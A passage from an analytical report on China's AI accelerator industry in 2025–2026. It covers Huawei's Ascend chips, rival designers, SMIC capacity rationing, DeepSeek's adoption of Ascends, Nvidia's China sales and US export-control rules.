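DeepSeek had this kind of trouble in 2025. After it released its R1 model in January, regulators encouraged it to switch from Nvidia's chips to Ascends, and it tried to train its next model, R2, on them. It couldn't complete a successful run even with Huawei's engineers on site, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, which cites the Financial Times. DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. This is stronger evidence than the general complaints because it concerns a specific model at a capable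 company that had the chipmaker's help. But several Chinese developers were thought to be training models on the 910C by November, according to Tom's Hardware's *China officials overseeing allocation of high-end AI chips, prioritizing homegrown options*. Smaller models, or runs with fewer chips, would give the hardware fewer opportunities to fail.

If the largest private companies were holding back, other buyers must have bought most of Huawei's 800,000 chips, and state-backed ones are the most likely candidates. Local governments were building AI data centres across China in 2025, and according to IDC, many of these projects came with implicit instructions to buy Chinese.

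### Cambricon and MetaX

Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, was the clearest commercial beneficiary of the push to replace Nvidia. It earned a record 1.03 billion yuan ($144 million) in the first half of 2025, after losing 533 million yuan a year earlier (Yeo and Li, 2025, *China AI chip leader Cambricon sees record earnings boost from DeepSeek*). Patel and colleagues describe its chip as popular with Chinese companies, especially ByteDance. Cambricon is also a core supplier of inference chips to Alibaba's cloud business, and the two companies are developing new chips together, according to *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, a 2026 Nikkei Asia report republished by KrASIA.

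Unlike Huawei, Cambricon doesn't run a large cloud service, which makes it an easier supplier for Alibaba to accept. But it shipped only about 116,000 cards in 2025, a seventh of Huawei's total, and it needs the same scarce manufacturing capacity at SMIC.

The Shanghai start-up MetaX worked around that shortage by using older, more accessible manufacturing technology and linking several smaller chips to make up for their limited power, according to a November Journal report cited in TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch*. The drawback, as with Huawei's 910D, is high electricity use. IDC puts MetaX's share of Chinese vendors' 2025 shipments at 4%, or about 66,000 cards.

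Nvidia still shipped around 2.2 million cards to China that year, more than all the Chinese vendors combined. This comparison only counts cards, and many of the Chinese ones were less powerful than Nvidia's.

### What Beijing bought, banned and rationed

China's government wanted the country to be able to develop AI without American chips. It set up an $8.4 billion AI investment fund, and its main chip fund put $2 billion into CXMT, the memory maker Huawei would soon need, according to Patel and colleagues.

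Chinese officials also tried to reduce demand for foreign chips. When Washington allowed Nvidia to resume H20 sales in the summer of 2025, they advised Chinese companies against buying the chips. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had described the resumption as necessary to get China to restart exports of materials American industry relied on. China was more interested in HBM, and asked the US to relax its controls on it in the trade talks. H20s would immediately give Chinese AI companies more computing power but reduce Huawei's sales, whereas imported HBM would let Huawei make more chips.

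By November the government had reportedly gone beyond advice and ordered all state-backed data centres to use only domestic AI chips, according to TrendForce. The order guaranteed Huawei and its Chinese competitors a market but did not increase the supply of chips.

Wei and colleagues reported that month that the shortage was so severe that the government had intervened in how SMIC distributed its output. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that officials were trying to put Huawei's needs first. A later KrASIA report supports this, citing Nikkei Asia's own unnamed sources, who said central and local governments helped decide how much capacity each chip designer received. Huawei had the most support, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, the computer maker Sugon, and smaller developers including MetaX.

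There was reason to ration SMIC's output even if memory was the tighter limit, as Patel and colleagues thought, because SMIC also had to serve other chip designers and make the processors for Huawei's phones. Patel and colleagues had predicted in September that SMIC would no longer be holding Huawei back by the end of the year. KrASIA puts China's advanced output at under 20,000 wafers, presumably per month. At the invented example's higher defect density, 800,000 910Cs a year would take about a third of that. Huawei could therefore have enough capacity, provided others went without. It would also need more from SMIC as its TSMC dies ran out.

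Estimates of total capacity differ greatly, so the size of the shortage is hard to judge. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC alone to reach 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, more than twice KrASIA's figure for the whole country. Saif Khan, who worked on export controls in the Biden administration, told the Journal that even five times the estimated Chinese output would not meet domestic demand.

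The government's longer-term answer was to expand production. KrASIA reports a target of 100,000 advanced wafers within one or two years, and one source mentioned a further 500,000 by 2030. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, had concentrated on older types of chip but joined the effort under government pressure, with some technical help from Huawei. Huawei-linked companies were also preparing their own plants. An executive at a foreign equipment maker that supplies SMIC doubted that production could grow very quickly while so many restrictions on tools remained.

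### Self-sufficiency against the next model

AI developers needed chips sooner than these plants could supply them. Wei and colleagues reported that a chip shortage had delayed DeepSeek's latest model, while the Financial Times attributed the delay to the failed attempt to train on Ascends. Both accounts could be right, since a company with plenty of Nvidia chips would have had less reason to try Ascends and could have recovered faster from the failure.

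Other developers rewrote their code for Ascends or looked for ways to keep using Nvidia. According to Tom's Hardware, some trained models through overseas subsidiaries, while others bought second-hand Nvidia chips or used grey-market brokers. Domestic chips used more electricity, and the Financial Times reported that local governments were offering ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent incentives to help with their power bills.

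There is a reasonable case for making developers put up with this. Epoch AI attributes much of Nvidia's software advantage to years of feedback from demanding customers, whose problems show its engineers what to fix. Huawei can't get the same feedback from companies that only test its chips and then buy Nvidia's. Orders also give SMIC the practice it needs to improve its yield. But developers work more slowly and finish models late, while Huawei and SMIC get most of the benefit, so a company competing to release the next model has little reason to volunteer.

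By December ByteDance, which had bought almost no Ascends in 2025, planned to spend more than 40 billion yuan ($5.6 billion) on them in 2026, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans to purchase $5.6 billion worth of Huawei’s Ascend* (2025). At the price customers were discussing for the 910C in 2024, that would buy nearly 200,000 chips. TechNode attributes the decision to the loss of H20 supplies in April and to rapidly growing use of ByteDance's cloud service and its chatbot, Doubao, neither of which relates to the quality of Huawei's chips.

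## What 2026 showed about Huawei's progress

Like ByteDance, other Chinese technology companies returned to Huawei, ordering far more Ascends in 2026. The Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million, nearly twice the 2025 total. Epoch AI cites that report without naming its reporters. The one 2026 story confirmed as Huang's, from November, describes how Chinese companies kept getting Nvidia's computing power despite the US restrictions.

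### The Ascend 950

Huawei makes the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same arithmetic circuits but different memory. The 950PR is for prefill, when a model processes the prompt. It entered mass production in March, according to Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026). The 950DT has faster memory, which suits decode, and Huawei planned to launch it in the fourth quarter.

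| Peak specifications | 950PR | 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit arithmetic, petaflops | 2 | 2 | 13.5 |
| Memory speed, terabytes a second | 1.6 | 4 | 8 |

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 would provide 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT, but the same memory speed per dollar.

Epoch AI counts the 950 as about half an H100 and the older 910C as about three-quarters of one. The two ratings aren't fully comparable, because Epoch AI rates the 950 on 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which the 910C doesn't support, and the 910C on 16-bit arithmetic. But the 950's smaller dies do have less room for arithmetic units.

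Huawei also used some of that room to make the chip easier to program. Earlier Ascends applied each instruction to a long row of numbers, and programmers had to arrange their data to fit. On Nvidia's chips, a programmer writes instructions for one small task and the hardware runs thousands of copies at the same time. The 950 can work this way too, which probably explains why customers told reporters it was more compatible with CUDA, Nvidia's software. RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, cited insiders who said in March that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order the 950PR and that Huawei intended to ship about 750,000 that year.

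The 950PR's weakness is its memory. Epoch AI thinks Huawei used something close to the cheaper memory found in phones because it couldn't get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If a chip has to read 100 gigabytes of parameters for each token, a 950PR could produce at most 16 tokens a second for one user, and a 950DT could produce at most 40.

None of these figures was measured with the chip running a model. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimated performance by modelling whole systems. In inference, a GB300 (Nvidia's B300 as installed in its 72-chip racks) had roughly three times the estimated performance of a 950DT and used about the same energy per token. In training, where arithmetic and communication matter more, it had eight to ten times the estimated performance. These ratios depend on the assumptions behind them, which include Huawei's own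 report of how fully it used its chips in an earlier training run.

### A supernode of 8,192 chips

Huawei's successor to the CloudMatrix 384, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links up to 8,192 chips and was due in the fourth quarter of 2026. A full system's peak speed in 4-bit arithmetic would match that of about 17 of Nvidia's 72-chip B300 racks.

The bigger system lacks one of the CloudMatrix's main advantages, a network that can carry every chip's traffic at full speed at once. Epoch AI says Huawei can't build such a network for thousands of chips. Huawei instead connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system. Data for a distant chip has to cross several shared links, any of which may be congested.

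Huawei advertises a connection of 2 terabytes a second per chip, probably counting both directions. This is how fast a chip can exchange data with the network. To know how fast data can cross the whole machine, a customer would need the bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the machine can send data to the other. Huawei doesn't publish it. Good software could keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips, but Epoch AI found too little evidence from real workloads to assume that it does.

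### The Tau scaling law

On 25 May 2026 Huawei's semiconductor chief, He Tingbo, presented a new approach to chip design, according to Bloomberg Law's *Why Huawei’s Chipmaking Plan Has Investors Buzzing* (2026). Huawei calls it the Tau scaling law. Cao (2026), in *Can Huawei’s ‘chip queen’ help China beat the US tech blockade?*, traces the idea to an ancient irrigation system in Sichuan, which He Tingbo said gave her an epiphany.

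For decades the industry improved chips mainly by shrinking transistors, but SMIC can't shrink them much further without EUV machines. Huawei proposes instead to reduce the time a system spends moving and processing data. It calls this time tau (τ), the Greek letter engineers use for the time a circuit takes to respond.

The savings could come from shorter wires. A signal has to charge the wire it travels along, and the time this takes is roughly proportional to the wire's resistance multiplied by its capacitance (τ = RC). Both increase with length, so halving a wire's length cuts the delay to about a quarter. Designers can also speed up long wires by adding amplifiers, but these use space and power.

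Huawei's main method of shortening wires is LogicFolding. It splits a circuit across two layers of silicon and bonds one on top of the other, so that some signals travel a short distance vertically instead of crossing the chip. For its first phone processor built this way, Huawei reports 54% more transistors per unit of area, 41% less power and a 13% higher peak clock speed. The density figure counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one, and the transistors themselves are no smaller.

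Tau scaling also involves connecting chips faster and writing software that keeps them busy. Nvidia works on both, so much of the "law" is ordinary engineering under a new name. It is also a plan, whereas Moore's law, the observation that transistor counts double about every two years, described a trend the industry had already seen. The first folded Ascend chip is due in 2030, so no Ascend yet provides evidence for the folding part.

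Large chips are harder to fold than phone processors. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of phone dies measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect density, about 35% of dies the size of the Ascend 950's would work, and 12% of dies measuring 800 square millimetres. If dies were bonded in pairs without testing, 49% of the phone-sized pairs would work, 12% of the 950-sized pairs and under 2% of the largest. Testing would avoid much of this loss, but it wouldn't help with heat. A phone chip draws about 10 watts and an Ascend draws hundreds, and in a stack the heat from one layer has to escape through or around the other.

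Brady Wang, an analyst quoted in Counterpoint Research's *China's Huawei reveals chip design breakthrough amid US sanctions* (2026), said cost, power, heat and system integration were major challenges, especially for AI servers. Wang thought China might narrow the gap in the short term but not close it. He Tingbo also acknowledged the overheating problem and the need for new design tools. Nvidia is expected to stack much denser dies in 2028, two years before Huawei is due to fold an Ascend chip.

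### DeepSeek comes back to Huawei

DeepSeek failed to train its R2 model on Ascends in 2025, but by the following summer it was one of Huawei's most committed customers. In July 2026, a transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng answering investors' questions leaked. According to Cunningham, Liang said DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he considered equivalent to 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Cunningham finds that ratio reasonable for inference but too generous to Huawei for training.

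In September, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek planned to order at least 160,000 950DTs for inference, ten times that allocation. At Epoch AI's assumed price, they would cost $3.2 billion. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, says the chips would go to a new data centre in Inner Mongolia and treats the plan as confirmation that China's build-out has moved from planning to execution. That conclusion is premature, since Huawei hadn't yet launched the chip.

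By December, DeepSeek was reporting that Ascend 950 chips already carried substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). This is better evidence than an order, because DeepSeek's users would notice if the chips were slow or unreliable. "Substantial" doesn't specify the share, though, and DeepSeek has a stake in Huawei's success. Two people familiar with the matter told The Information that DeepSeek was helping to design Huawei's future processors (*How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips*).

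It is less clear how much DeepSeek relies on Huawei's chips for training. Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Ascends for some of the training of V4, the model it previewed in April. Cunningham thinks 16,000 chips could have handled much of the post-training, but found no proof that DeepSeek did the much larger initial training run on them. Liang told investors that training on more domestic chips was a priority and that he expected Huawei to begin delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

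The best evidence that Chinese chips can handle an initial training run comes from Meituan, a food-delivery company. It says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators without having to go back to an earlier saved copy. Meituan didn't name the chip, but said each had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800. That rules out the 910C and the 950, and Cunningham thinks it was the older 910B or something similar. The model uses about 48 billion parameters per token and was trained on 35 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter for each token, the run took around 10²⁵ operations. Meituan didn't disclose how long this took or how often chips failed, and LongCat performs well below the leading models.

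A more ambitious run, such as training a model like Kimi K3 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, would be possible but slow. Cunningham estimates that it would take about 49 days on 50,000 Huawei 950DTs, compared with about five on the same number of Nvidia GB300s. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appeared to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

### Revenue and output

Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Reuters took these figures from the Financial Times and couldn't immediately verify them. The FT's sources based the forecast on orders Huawei had already received, mostly for the 950PR. The figures imply revenue of $8,000 to $9,500 per Ascend shipped, far below the $28,600 price customers were discussing in 2024. Huawei may have lowered its prices, or it may not count the chips it installs in its own cloud as sales.

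DeepSeek wants the chip that Huawei can make in the smallest numbers. Epoch AI estimates 2026 output by tracing each type of chip to a likely source of memory.

| Chip | Likely memory source | Estimated 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Domestic non-HBM memory | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

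Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million chips matches the Journal's figure, but it comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship. DeepSeek's order would take half the 950DTs. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative, and it assumes that this year's 950DTs have 96 gigabytes of memory instead of the announced 144. If Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, its share could stay around 1% through 2028.

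Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia gives a rough check on what the company has installed. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to count the cooling units on the site's roofs. They calculated how much heat the units could remove and, from that, how much power the computers could draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for dense AI servers, and three showed signs of operating, such as blurred fan blades and water vapour.

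The images can't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from Huawei's sales about four months before each building opened. They estimated 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. Together these equal about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Only two of the Chinese sites they reviewed were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

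Horinger is evidence about Huawei's older chips, but the newer 950DT wouldn't lead to a very different conclusion. DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would also add up to about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, far below what Colossus 2 has now.

### Nvidia's business with China

In October Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China in both sales and market share, according to DIGITIMES. Three weeks later DIGITIMES reported that Nvidia's lead had shrunk by 80% in a year, which means Nvidia was still ahead. Jensen Huang had seemed to agree with Xu, saying that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the market to Huawei, according to eWeek's *Jensen Huang*.

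The November story by Emont and colleagues, including Raffaele Huang, makes that concession hard to take literally. Nvidia earned $12.4 billion in China from January to July 2026, 7% of its worldwide revenue. That is slightly more than Huawei expected from AI chips in the whole year, though Nvidia also sells other products. Analysts told the Journal that Chinese customers accounted for many billions more in revenue recorded elsewhere. Culper Research estimated that Chinese demand made up over 20% of Nvidia's revenue in its last financial year, but Culper is a short seller, so it profits when share prices fall.

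Chinese companies either smuggled chips or rented computing power abroad. Engineers told the Journal that having the hardware nearby made it easier to test, train and refine the most powerful models. Companies that rented didn't have to move chips across a border, and much of the renting happened in Southeast Asia. James Chai, a researcher at Singapore's ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute, said Chinese demand explained why the region's data centres were so large.

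The evidence on smuggling includes shipping documents showing that Megaspeed, one of Nvidia's Asian partners, arranged shipments of almost $12 billion of high-end Nvidia processors to Chinese companies between March 2024 and June 2025. The documents list orders for hundreds of thousands of chips, but not deliveries or where the chips came from, so they don't show how much reached China. Megaspeed said its business was legal and complied with US export controls, and that it had hired outside lawyers to investigate. Nvidia said it did everything it could to prevent smuggling.

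Jensen Huang resigned in November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him less than two weeks later, on the 23rd, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*. Nvidia also announced a board committee on export controls and began looking for a chief compliance officer.

### The rule on remote access

On 16 November Washington announced restrictions on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres. The rule took effect three days later. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

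A company that can no longer rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia has to buy chips for use at home, and Huawei is the largest Chinese supplier. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Chinese companies had remote access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026, on course for 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Replacing the 2026 capacity alone would take more than Huawei's entire output for the year.

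Huawei can't produce that many chips while memory is scarce, so at first the rule is more likely to lengthen its waiting list than to increase its shipments. Huawei could still benefit, because customers with no alternative will pay more and put more work into adapting their code. The developers would lose out. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expected to take a year or more between major releases, twice as long as before, if it lost overseas access entirely. The research firm Gavekal Technologies (2026) reported that Chinese developers were growing more pessimistic and saw themselves falling further behind the American labs.

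### Did the controls backfire?

McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks that Huawei can't catch up and that the controls should stay. He argues that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it wouldn't reach half of Nvidia's output. That looks exaggerated, because a hundred times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production would be 88 million H100-equivalents, most of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. But nobody expects Huawei to grow that fast, and Epoch AI also thinks it is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

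McGuire also warns against selling China the H200, because three million of them in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. This fits Epoch AI's estimates, since each H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100 and Huawei's total output for 2026 is under a million H100-equivalents.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that US export controls strengthened Huawei. Huawei's sales support this view, since Alibaba and ByteDance had avoided large orders while they could get Nvidia's chips, but both planned to buy the 950PR once Nvidia supplies became uncertain. China also gave Huawei billions in grants after the US imposed the controls, according to Fox News' *China’s routing of Biden in chip war with US* (2026). Huawei now works with DeepSeek, the kind of demanding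 customer that helped Nvidia improve its software.

Both can be right, because a company can gain customers at home while its country has less computing power than it would with free access to Nvidia's chips. The shortage seems to be the larger effect for the next few years. The ITIF's argument is stronger over a longer period, if guaranteed sales pay for chips and software that Huawei wouldn't otherwise have developed. It is hard to say how much of this the controls caused, since Beijing was already funding a domestic chip industry before they began.

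Nvidia argues that selling to China keeps developers there dependent on American technology. But lifting export controls would only achieve this if Beijing let companies buy the chips, and in 2025 it discouraged them from buying the H20. According to eWeek, there was still no sign that Beijing would open the market to the H200 after Jensen Huang travelled to China with Donald Trump in 2026.

Even if the controls stay, there is still the question of what they should cover. Huawei's plan for the 2030s depends on bonding layers of silicon together, and Epoch AI found that China can still freely import most of the machines needed to do this.
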